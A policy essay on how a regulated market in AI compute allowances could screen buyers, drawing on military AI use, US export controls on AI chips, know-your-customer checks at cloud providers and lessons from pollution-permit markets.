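Outsiders can't be sure which models the system used. CSIS, which had seen unpublished Palantir documents, named only Claude and considered it unclear which other companies' models would join it. In June the US Department of Justice told a federal court in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had worked through Maven during the same campaign and had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. A regulator would have very little evidence for assigning the harm from particular strikes to particular developers.

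In September, Anthropic disclosed that an account linked to Iran had used Claude to track American naval positions from public data and compile "targeting handbooks." It was unclear whether Iran had used the results in any operation, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). Anthropic could detect and disrupt that account, but it had no comparable view of what the Pentagon did on classified networks.

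In a compute market, Anthropic would have held the allowances used to train Claude. A regulator that examined only Anthropic's aims would have missed the aims of the Pentagon and of the people behind the Iranian account.

### Changing owners and government pressure

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that Google agreed in 2026 to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, although more than 600 employees had demanded that it not supply AI for classified operations. A risk weight based on Google's position in 2018 would have been wrong in 2026. A company's ownership can also change, as when Musk merged xAI into his space company SpaceX in February 2026 and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Elections can change a government's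 aims just as quickly.

A government can also pressure a company to change how customers may use its models. When Anthropic and the Pentagon renegotiated a contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results at first.

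Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a company's own aims matter. But it limited the government much less than it limited Anthropic, because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google reached agreements with the Pentagon. In March the government acknowledged that it was still using Claude in the war, even though it had ended its contracts with the company. A regulator that gave Anthropic a low weight because of its principles might be right about the company but still misjudge how the American military would use AI.

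The court filing about Grok shows how a government might resist a limit on compute. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI for running gas turbines without permits to power its data centers. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit and submitted a statement from the Pentagon's AI chief. He called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security" and warned of the damage if "limited reserve compute capability" kept the military from using and upgrading it. The legal publication Lawfare called the department's argument novel. A compute cap would restrict xAI much more directly than a pollution suit, so a regulator that told xAI it had run out of allowances could expect the same argument.

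### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

Governments would disagree about which aims are dangerous even if they knew every holder's aims. The US government worries about Chinese compute because China might overtake the United States, while the Chinese government objects that American chip controls hold back Chinese companies.

Their leaders also disagreed about limits on AI in the autumn of 2026. On 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," while Xi said its development must stay "always under human control," according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called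 for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Both positions also serve national interests. A country that believes it is ahead has more to lose from a limit than one that is trying to catch up and would benefit from limiting the leader. Xi's statements are therefore weak evidence that a Chinese developer would use compute more safely than an American one.

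The two governments did agree in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails," BigGo Finance reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

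Testing buyers of compute against the principle would probably exclude very few of them. By Amodei's account, the American campaign in Iran already met it. A stricter test might be based on how long a person spends reviewing each target, but armies are unlikely to let foreign inspectors measure this.

Countries disagree about which buyers are dangerous. In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations called American and Israeli military AI an "instrument of aggression." Iran would presumably rate American developers among the most dangerous buyers, and the United States would want to keep Iran out of the market.

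Some countries may fear whichever power is ahead. Suppose the United States holds 600 allowances and China holds 300, and the danger to a third country depends on the gap between them.

| | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| After the US sells China 100 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| After the US sells China another 200 | 300 | 600 | 300 |

The first sale makes the third country safer, and the second returns it to its original level of safety. The United States might dislike both sales, while China might welcome both. A fixed weight for American or Chinese holders can't represent the third country's view, because the danger it sees in either power depends on what the other holds.

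Countries without a leading AI company may worry more about being excluded than about either power. Xi aimed his open-source network at developing economies, many of which are in that position. Such countries would want low weights for newcomers, even if newcomers had less experience with safety. Nearly all governments might agree to bar terrorist groups and criminal gangs, but these groups were unlikely to use much of the world's compute anyway.

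### Trading blocs, conduct rules and a neutral body

If rivals can't agree on each other's aims, they could each trade only with countries they trust. Governments would first negotiate how many allowances each bloc gets, and companies would then trade within their own bloc. No sale could change the balance between the blocs, so the rivals would not need to judge each other's buyers. They would give up some profitable trades, since a bloc where an allowance is worth 5 could not sell it to a bloc where it is worth 12. Agreeing on the original split might also be as hard as agreeing on aims.

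Belfield describes a closer form of cooperation within a bloc, in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs as a joint public-private project. He argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or single countries. Agreements with adversaries come only in the last phase of his plan. Until then, a powerful allied project could frighten a rival into taking more risks.

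Conduct rules would instead let anyone who met certain standards buy allowances, whatever their nationality. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, another of Belfield's proposals, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI. Governments could apply the same condition to allowances. Chinese and American companies would then face the same test, and a country that failed could qualify later by changing its rules.

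Military use is the hardest use for such a test to cover. The American government refused to accept Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a contract with its own supplier, so it seems unlikely to accept them in a treaty. A test that exempted armed forces would leave out the use that rival governments fear most.

A neutral body could run the tests. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Besides monitoring compliance, it would promote research and share the benefits of AI, which might reassure countries that fear exclusion. Nuclear inspectors can do their work without knowing a government's intentions, because they count material and check that none is missing. AI inspectors could similarly check how much compute each holder used.

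Finding out what the holder used the compute for would be harder. In one method Belfield describes, an inspector sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector doesn't learn what the chips are computing, which protects trade secrets but also makes it impossible to tell a targeting system from a shopping assistant by this method.

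Trump's opposition to global rules makes such an agency unlikely in the near future, and Belfield himself expected institutions like it to take years or decades to build. Trading within blocs requires the least trust of the three options, so it seems the most realistic for the United States and China. Conduct rules could work sooner among countries that already cooperate.

### Is judging aims a cover for economic rivalry?

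Critics of screening buyers by their aims can argue that governments would use it to protect their own companies. American policy gives some grounds for this suspicion. An executive order quoted in the Justice Department's filing commits the country to "America's global AI dominance" and lists both economic competitiveness and national security among the reasons. If the United States refused a Chinese company an allowance under such a policy, the company could not tell whether American officials feared its military links or its low prices. The officials may not always be able to separate the two concerns either. A Chinese official who turned away an American buyer would face the same suspicion.

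If a regulator ignores aims, the richest bidder can buy a military advantage. Suppose a unit is worth 8 to a commercial developer and 20 to a government that wants to dominate its neighbors. The government would outbid the developer every time. Weights based on safety and security would not necessarily stop the government, because its laboratories might be careful and very well guarded. Military AI budgets are already large. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

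The reply is stronger than the objection for purchases large enough to change the balance of power. It is weaker for small commercial purchases, where a refusal is more likely to protect a domestic company than to prevent a war. Requiring governments to apply any test to their own developers first could reduce abuse. A rule against buyers that supply armed forces would then exclude xAI, OpenAI and Google along with many of their foreign rivals, which would give the United States a reason to propose a narrower rule.

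Regulators could also limit the share of allowances that any one country's government and companies may jointly hold. This would address the fear of military dominance without requiring anyone to judge intentions, and it would apply equally to the United States and China. It would not prevent surveillance or small military projects, which may need little compute. Regulators would also have to decide which country each company belongs to, even when a company such as Anthropic is fighting its own government in court.

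## How buyers could be screened and approved

Governments and companies already decide who can obtain large amounts of computing power, mostly to enforce American export controls on AI chips. None of their rules covers tradable allowances, but a compute market could use the same methods and would face the same attempts to get around them.

### Know-your-customer checks at cloud companies

A chip maker can't take back a chip it has shipped abroad, but a cloud company that rents out chips can cut off a customer at any time. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks do to detect money laundering. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips, and Chinese companies could rent chips that they could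 not legally import. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they thought it would take business from American companies and push China to build its own alternatives.

The checks would apply above a threshold. Cloud companies can work out from their billing records how many operations a customer has used, without looking at its data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train models like GPT-4, which few projects then reached. A customer approaching the threshold would have to go through the checks before crossing it:

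1. The customer provides proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identity of its beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it.
2. The cloud company verifies these details, for example against government registries.
3. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the compute for. If it plans to sublet any, the cloud company looks into the subtenants.
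4. The cloud company compares the customer with a government list of warning signs, such as close ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. It reports any match to the government.
5. After approval, the cloud company watches for purchases that go beyond the stated project, and for use that looks like training when the customer had described inference.
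6. The cloud company keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The customer's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. A provider can get clues from the number of chips, how they are networked and how many hours they run, but training and inference can both use a great deal of compute. Some cloud services are also built so that the provider cannot see a customer's data.

Experience in banking suggests that customers will look for ways around a threshold. American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across several days or accounts. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim want the companies to share information to catch this, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Reporting rules also have to be enforced. Few banks complied with theirs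 between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports.

European carbon registries already run identity checks of this kind but do no further screening, which a compute regulator would have to do. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies could also confirm a customer's safety and cybersecurity practices if the government made them mandatory.

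### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a much more detailed attempt to sort buyers. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to any country would have needed a license or an exception. Which one applied would have depended on where the buyer was based, how much computing power it wanted and how well it would protect the chips.

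The bureau measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP). A single chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Buyer's location and headquarters | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
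| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Generally no license, if the buyer promised not to pass on chips or large-scale remote access to companies based elsewhere |
| China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo | Refusal in almost all cases |
| Everywhere else | Licenses up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with an exception for small orders |

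The limit of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H200s. A government could get up to twice that amount by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. Once licensed sales reached the limit, the bureau would refuse further applications. Each application had to include a purchase order, which made it hard for a company to reserve part of its country's quota without a real sale. These quotas resembled a cap on compute without a market, since a country could not sell its unused share to one that needed more.

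Large buyers could avoid the national limit by becoming validated end users, which are approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a version of this status for data centers, and the Diffusion Rule later divided it into two kinds.

Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could become universal validated end users, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries with a single approval. They could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The bureau counted parents and subsidiaries together, so a company could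 not avoid these limits by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

National validated end users could be based anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but they needed approval for each country where they wanted to build. Each company's limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H200s) in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion (about 320,000 H200s) in 2027. The bureau set these limits about a year behind the chip clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, so even a company that passed every check had to stay a generation behind.

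Both kinds of applicant had to accept security conditions for their data centers and disclose their dealings with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries. The bureau recognized that different companies may own the chips in a data center, operate them, guard the building, or control who can log in. If the owner and operator were different companies, both needed approval, and the bureau could demand written assurances from the other companies. A universal validated end user had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site.

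The rule also controlled model weights. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have required a license, which the bureau would normally have refused for destinations outside the partner group. Companies based in the partner group could still store such weights in most other countries if they met extra security requirements. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It didn't cover open models, or closed models less capable than the best open one, because anyone could already obtain something at least as good.

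Exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally rescinded most of it, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Diffusion Rule is therefore useful as a design, but it provides no evidence about how well such a system would work.

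### The rule on remote access

For years, renting out computing power did not count as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

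The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The threshold equals about 760 H200s, which would do about 5 × 10^25 operations in a year at full speed. That is about a twentieth of what Bornstein and Bedi estimate for the largest training runs, so the rule restricts customers with far less computing than the leading developers.

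A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centers. But data centers count together if they are linked, meaning they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Joining several of them for one large training run would probably make them linked.

The rule also covers changes after the original sale. Suppose a data center buys chips to serve local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement can then apply even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

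A rule that depends on what exporters know could give them a reason not to ask about their customers. The rule therefore also requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control," according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies operating in those countries are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed, and data centers running recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access rule.

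The headquarters test doesn't measure how carefully a customer works. A data center falls under the rule if it rents 1,000 H200s to Alibaba Cloud but not if it rents them to xAI or Mistral, even though Alibaba Cloud scored higher than either in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. The test may make sense for a government worried about Chinese military power, but it would be a poor way to find the developers most likely to cause an accident.

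### Three ways to screen buyers of allowances

A regulator of compute allowances could approve buyers in advance, approve each trade or exclude whole categories of buyer. American export controls provide an example of each.

| Method | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Validated end users | Approved buyers can trade quickly | Approvals go out of date |
| Approval of each trade | H200 licenses for China | The regulator sees the amount and purpose of each purchase | Every trade has to wait |
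| Excluded categories | Restrictions based on headquarters | Cheap and predictable | Shuts out careful buyers and lets in careless ones |

An approved list suits companies that trade often. It can include a ceiling for each company, as the list of national validated end users did. A ceiling would be useful because a developer that can safely use 50 units of compute may not be ready to use 5,000.

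Officials have approved individual sales of chips such as the H200 to China since January 2026. Under the Federal Register conditions, a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that banned organizations can't use the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026) notes that this includes customers who rent computing power after the sale. Exporters must also give the government a list of intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A regulator of allowances could ask for the same information before a large trade.

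Excluding whole categories of buyers works best for those no regulator would approve, such as companies under sanctions. If regulators relied on this method alone, anyone outside the excluded categories could buy allowances, however poorly they secured their models.

A combination makes more sense. The regulator could exclude a few categories of buyer, let approved companies trade up to a ceiling, and review any purchase that would take a company above it. It would also have to check companies that received free allowances, since they might never buy any and so never come up for review.

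Allowances would be easier to control than chips in one respect. A data center can run its chips for years after an approval, but a developer that has used the compute its allowance covers has to obtain more to continue, which gives the regulator another chance to examine the developer.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, wants allowances for a training run of 100 units on rented chips.

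The regulator first checks who owns Larkfield. Its four founders hold 10% each, and three investment funds hold 20% each. Each fund is below the 25% threshold for a beneficial owner, but the regulator finds that one investor controls all three, and therefore 60% of the company. She has no links to sanctioned organizations, so the application goes ahead.

Auditors then examine Larkfield's safety practices. They confirm that it tests its models for dangerous abilities and that its chief scientist can stop a release, though she has never done so. The regulator gives Larkfield a risk weight of 2.

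The security check covers the cloud company as well as Larkfield, because the model could be stolen from either. The cloud company could probably keep out organized criminals, but Larkfield could not keep them out of its own offices. The regulator therefore requires the model weights to stay in the cloud company's data center.

Larkfield says it will build a model for drug research and do no military work. The regulator can't verify this, so it makes keeping to that plan a condition of approval. It also asks the cloud company to report any use that doesn't fit a single training run.

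The approval lets Larkfield use up to 100 units at a named data center within a year. At a weight of 2 allowances per unit, it needs 200 allowances. It can't sublet the compute, and it must report within ten days any change in its owners, senior safety staff or military contracts.

Six months later, after Larkfield has used 60 units, the investor secretly sells her funds to an arms manufacturer. The regulator finds out, revokes the approval and orders the cloud company to stop the run. Larkfield still has 80 allowances, enough for the remaining 40 units. If the regulator confiscated them, other companies would have more reason to hide changes of ownership. It would be better to let Larkfield sell the allowances to an approved buyer and fine the company separately for failing to report the investor's sale.

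Stopping the training run doesn't delete the partly trained model. The approval should therefore state that if it is revoked, the cloud company will lock the model weights and nobody may move them without permission.

### Getting around a check made only once

A company that fails the checks can sometimes buy through a subsidiary that passes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. Subsidiaries can also help a company stay below a threshold. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, for each company that owned the chips. A group with ten such companies might have claimed 17,000. To prevent this with allowances, the regulator would have to add up the holdings of every company with the same ultimate owner.

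A banned buyer could also acquire an approved company, along with its allowances and its place on the list. To prevent this, an approval could lapse whenever control of the company changes. The legal definition of control would need to cover more than share ownership, since a lender or major customer may be able to tell a small developer what to do.

When an approved company leases out its computing power, it keeps its allowances and chips, but the customer decides what to run on them. The best-known suspected case of abuse involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped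 through the country to Malaysia.

If the suspicions are correct, the Megaspeed case shows two ways around a check. Renting out the chips gave Chinese companies computing power without moving any hardware, and this was generally legal until November. Diverting the chips would have put them beyond the seller's control. An allowance regulator could address leasing by requiring holders to name whoever controls each large computing job, including any subtenants. Diversion is harder to address, because someone running chips in secret would not surrender allowances.

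Resale is the simplest way around a check that covers only the original buyer. An approved company buys allowances, then transfers them to a company that could not have bought them itself. The registry can block this if every recipient needs approval. But the registry would not show a private contract in which the approved company keeps the allowances in its account and promises to use them as someone else directs. The regulator would have to ban such contracts and inspect companies whose use of compute didn't match their business.

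The incentive to evade controls can be large. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that black-market prices for racks of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. A cap on compute would make allowances scarce too, and excluded buyers would have the most reason to pay a middleman.

### Who should decide

Sellers know their customers and can act quickly, but they also want to make sales. The US government says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. Johnson cites reports that the deals between the two companies totaled $12 billion.

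Nvidia has since reportedly told cloud companies that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The results of this test could differ greatly from those of the government's. If revenue is proportional to compute, a cloud company with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the government's threshold. A company with 1,000 could rent them 490 and stay below the threshold. A private rule like this can protect the seller's reputation without limiting how much compute Chinese customers can rent, which is what worries the government.

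Government agencies have their own conflicts. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau did not write.

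If trade negotiations can influence approvals, other countries may learn little from them about whether a buyer is safe. A better arrangement would separate technical findings from political decisions. Independent auditors could report on safety and security, and the registry could establish who owns the company. A regulator would then decide by published criteria and explain any refusal in writing. Ministers could still exclude a buyer on national security grounds, but they would have to take responsibility for the decision and could not present it as a safety finding.

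Governments would have to decide whether to accept each other's approvals. A country that approved careless companies could attract business from stricter countries, and all the others would share the danger. Governments could accept approvals only from countries whose regulators met an agreed standard, as Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would require for chip imports.

### The costs of wrong decisions

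Screening mistakes can let dangerous developers obtain compute or keep it from people who would use it well. Suppose 100 companies each want to buy 100 units from developers like A, who value a unit at 5 and do expected harm of 1 with it. Every applicant values a unit at 8. Safe applicants would also do expected harm of 1 per unit, so each 100-unit sale to them adds 300 to total welfare. Dangerous applicants would do expected harm of 50 per unit, so each sale to them subtracts 4,600.

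Now suppose the regulator's checks catch 80% of dangerous applicants but wrongly refuse 20% of safe ones. The table shows the effect on total welfare, excluding the cost of the checks.

| Share of applicants that are dangerous | Approve everyone | Use the checks | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −19,000 | +12,400 | 0 |
| 1% | +25,100 | +22,840 | 0 |

If 10% of applicants are dangerous, these unreliable checks are much better than either an open market or a ban. If only 1% are, the checks do slightly more harm than good because they turn away so many safe companies. The break-even point is about 1.6%. All these numbers are invented, and a regulator would not know the true share of dangerous applicants. That share would also change over time, since lax checks attract buyers that expect to fail elsewhere.

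The harm from a wrong approval matters even more than the share of dangerous applicants. If dangerous applicants did expected harm of 6 per unit, like B in the earlier example, approving one would cause a loss of only 200. The regulator would then do better to approve everyone in both cases. Strict checks therefore make most sense for purchases large enough to train a model that could do severe damage.

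Officials may still refuse too often, because they are likely to be blamed for approving a company that causes a disaster but not for refusing a careful company that would have built a useful model. Deadlines, written reasons and an independent appeal would make wrong refusals easier to notice.

### Could established companies keep out newcomers?

Established developers could benefit from strict screening even if it did little for safety. Suppose an application costs 100, whatever the size of the purchase, and a buyer and seller together gain 3 for each unit they trade, as in the example above. A newcomer that wants 20 units would not apply, because the trade would produce a total gain of only 60. For an established company buying 1,000 units, the application would cost only a thirtieth of the 3,000 gain. Every newcomer that stayed away would also leave more allowances for the established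 companies, probably at a lower price.

Compliance can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect the burden in AI to be much lighter, because their threshold would affect only a few customers of a few large cloud companies.

Cloud companies that check buyers may also compete with them. Google, for example, rents out chips and develops AI models, so it could learn a rival's plans from an application or find reasons to delay it. Microsoft publicly called for know-your-customer checks before Egan and Heim made their proposal. Its support doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a reason not to let companies that compete with the applicants make the final decision.

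Established companies could also influence the standards. They have the most experience with advanced AI, so a regulator would consult them. They might recommend procedures they already follow but a company with 20 employees could not afford. The regulator could instead specify results, such as preventing organized criminals from obtaining the model weights, and let each company decide how to achieve them. It should also require established companies to meet the same terms as newcomers when they renew their approvals.

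A simpler check for small purchases would help newcomers the most. It would also give large buyers a reason to split their purchases among small companies they owned, so the regulator would still need to know who owned even the smallest buyer.

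## What screening does to market liquidity

Screening leaves sellers of allowances with fewer customers, because some companies fail the check and others decide that applying isn't worth the trouble. A market is liquid if people can buy or sell quickly, close to the recent price, without moving it much. In a thin market, trades are so rare that prices are unreliable and trading partners are hard to find.

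A cap with a thin market still limits total compute, but at a higher cost, because allowances stay with holders that have little use for them. Developers also need a reliable price to decide whether to buy allowances or invest in more efficient methods, and a regulator can use the price to judge how tight the cap is.

### Fewer buyers and larger minimum trades

Suppose 20 companies own allowances and any of them may buy from any other. Each can sell to 19 others, which makes 380 possible seller-buyer pairs. If screening allows only five of them to buy, each of the five can still buy from 19 others, but the number of pairs falls to 95.

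Most pairs of companies have no reason to trade at any given moment, so a seller depends on how often a buyer appears. If each company independently has a 10% chance of wanting allowances in a given week, a seller in the open market has an 86% chance of finding at least one interested buyer. If only the five may buy, the chance falls to 41% for a seller that isn't one of them.

Approval also takes time and money. Suppose one developer values a unit at 5 and another, equally safe, values it at 8, so together they gain 3 per unit sold. If each approval costs them 600, a sale of fewer than 200 units isn't worth making.

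Delay and uncertainty raise that minimum. If the buyer's rivals are getting ahead, a unit's value to the buyer may fall by 0.50 for each month of waiting. After a four-month review, the unit is worth 6 and the gain has fallen to 1. The parties may also have only an even chance of approval and have to pay the 600 either way.

| | Expected gain per unit | Smallest trade worth making |
|---|---|---|
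| Certain approval, no delay | 3 | 200 units |
| Certain approval after four months | 1 | 600 units |
| 50% chance of approval after four months | 0.50 | 1,200 units |

Sellers also get lower prices. Suppose four developers would pay up to 12, 10, 8 and 6 for a unit. If all four bid against each other, the price rises to about 10, where the second-highest bidder drops out. If only the two lowest bidders are approved, the price stops at about 6, and the unit goes to the developer that values it at 8 instead of the one that values it at 12. Whether society loses from this depends on how dangerous the two excluded bidders are.

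An approved buyer with few competitors can push the price down further by buying less than it wants. Suppose a single approved developer values every unit at 8. Some holders would sell it 100 units for 3 each, and others would sell it another 100 for 6 each. It has to pay everyone the same price. It would gain 400 by buying all 200 units at 6, but 500 by buying 100 units at 3. It therefore offers 3, and the other 100 units stay with holders that value them less than it does.

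Hahn and Stavins point out that a large company may also buy more allowances than it needs in order to raise its rivals' costs. They cite a result from Liski and Montero (2009) that large buyers can't hold the price down if companies can save allowances for later. In the example, once the developer has bought 100 units at 3, it would still gain by buying the rest at 6. Sellers who foresee this can refuse the low offer and wait. The drawback, discussed earlier, is that saving also lets a holder stockpile allowances for a sudden large training run.

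### How transaction costs change who ends up with allowances

The economist Robert Stavins explained in the magazine Resources in May 1995 why transaction costs like these matter in permit markets. Transaction costs include the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and obtaining any approval. Stavins also counts the cost of monitoring and enforcing trades, which governments usually bear.

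Transaction costs use up resources in trades that go ahead and prevent others, so the total loss is usually larger than what traders spend. Suppose two companies pay 600 for an approval, and five other pairs give up sales that would each have gained the pair 500. The total loss is 3,100, including the 2,500 in forgone gains. Most of the burden falls on whichever partner is less flexible, regardless of who pays the fees. In a compute market, that would often be a developer that runs short of allowances in the middle of a training run.

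Stavins advised governments not to require approval before each trade, because it discourages trading. He was writing about pollution markets, where the cap is the main limit on harm. Approval may give a compute regulator much more protection, so his advice is better evidence that screening reduces trading than that regulators should avoid it.

These costs also affect the independence property, under which allowances end up with the same users no matter who receives them first. According to Hahn and Stavins, the property holds if each additional unit costs the same to trade. It fails if larger trades cost less per unit, as they do when approval costs the same for a trade of any size.

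The two equally safe developers from the earlier example have 300 allowances between them, and approval of a sale costs 600. If the regulator gives all 300 to the developer that values them at 5, selling them to the other gains 900, so the sale goes ahead. If the regulator gives each developer 150, selling the first developer's 150 would gain only 450, so nobody trades. The worse initial allocation therefore leads to a better final allocation, because all 300 allowances end up with the developer that values them more.

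That result changes if large trades are less likely to get approval. Suppose the regulator approves a transfer of 300 units only 60% of the time. The expected gain is 540, which is less than the cost of applying, so all 300 allowances stay with the developer that values them less. Hahn and Stavins cite work by Montero (1998) showing that when approval is uncertain and depends on the size of the trade, a worse initial allocation leads to a worse outcome. A compute regulator would probably examine large purchases most closely, so Montero's case seems more relevant.

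A government that screens buyers therefore can't hand out free allowances to win votes and rely on the market to move the allowances to where they do the most good. But screening also gives it some control that an open market doesn't. In the earlier example, careful developer A sold 100 units to the more dangerous B, and together they gained 300. If applying had cost them 600, they wouldn't have traded, even with approval guaranteed. A high application cost is a crude safeguard, though, because it would also stop a harmless sale of 100 units, and B could still afford to apply to buy 1,000.

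### What happened in earlier permit markets

A program for trading water-pollution permits on Wisconsin's Fox River failed to deliver its promised savings. Stavins wrote in Resources that administrative requirements had essentially eliminated the potential gains from trade. He did not separate the approval of trades from other paperwork, so the case shows that official requirements can ruin a permit market, but not how much of the damage came from requiring approval.

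More detailed figures exist for the emission credits that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in the 1970s. A company that cut its emissions below its permitted level earned credits it could use elsewhere or sell. In *The Market for Bads*, Hahn and Hester estimated how often companies had used each of the EPA's programs by the end of 1985.

| Program | What it allowed | Uses | Estimated savings |
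|---|---|---|---|
| Netting (from 1974) | Offsetting a new source with cuts elsewhere in the same plant | 8,000 | $4 billion |
| Offsets (from 1976) | Building in a polluted area in return for larger cuts at existing sources | 1,000 to 2,000 | Not estimated |
| Bubbles with federal approval (from 1979) | Choosing where in a plant to make the required cuts | 42 | $300 million |
| Bubbles with state approval (from 1981) | The same | 90 | $135 million |
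| Banking (from 1979) | Saving credits for later | 100 | Very small |

Almost all the savings came from changes within a single company. Trade between companies, which is what a compute market would need, was rare.

Comparing bubbles approved by the EPA with those approved by states gives a rough test of what approval does. At first the EPA had to approve every bubble. In 1981 it let New Jersey give final approval, and several other states later got the same power. By 1985, states had approved more than twice as many bubbles as the EPA. The average federal bubble saved about $7.1 million, and the average state bubble saved $1.5 million. This pattern would make sense if federal approval was so burdensome that only large savings justified it. But the federal cases may also have involved larger plants, so the savings might have differed anyway.

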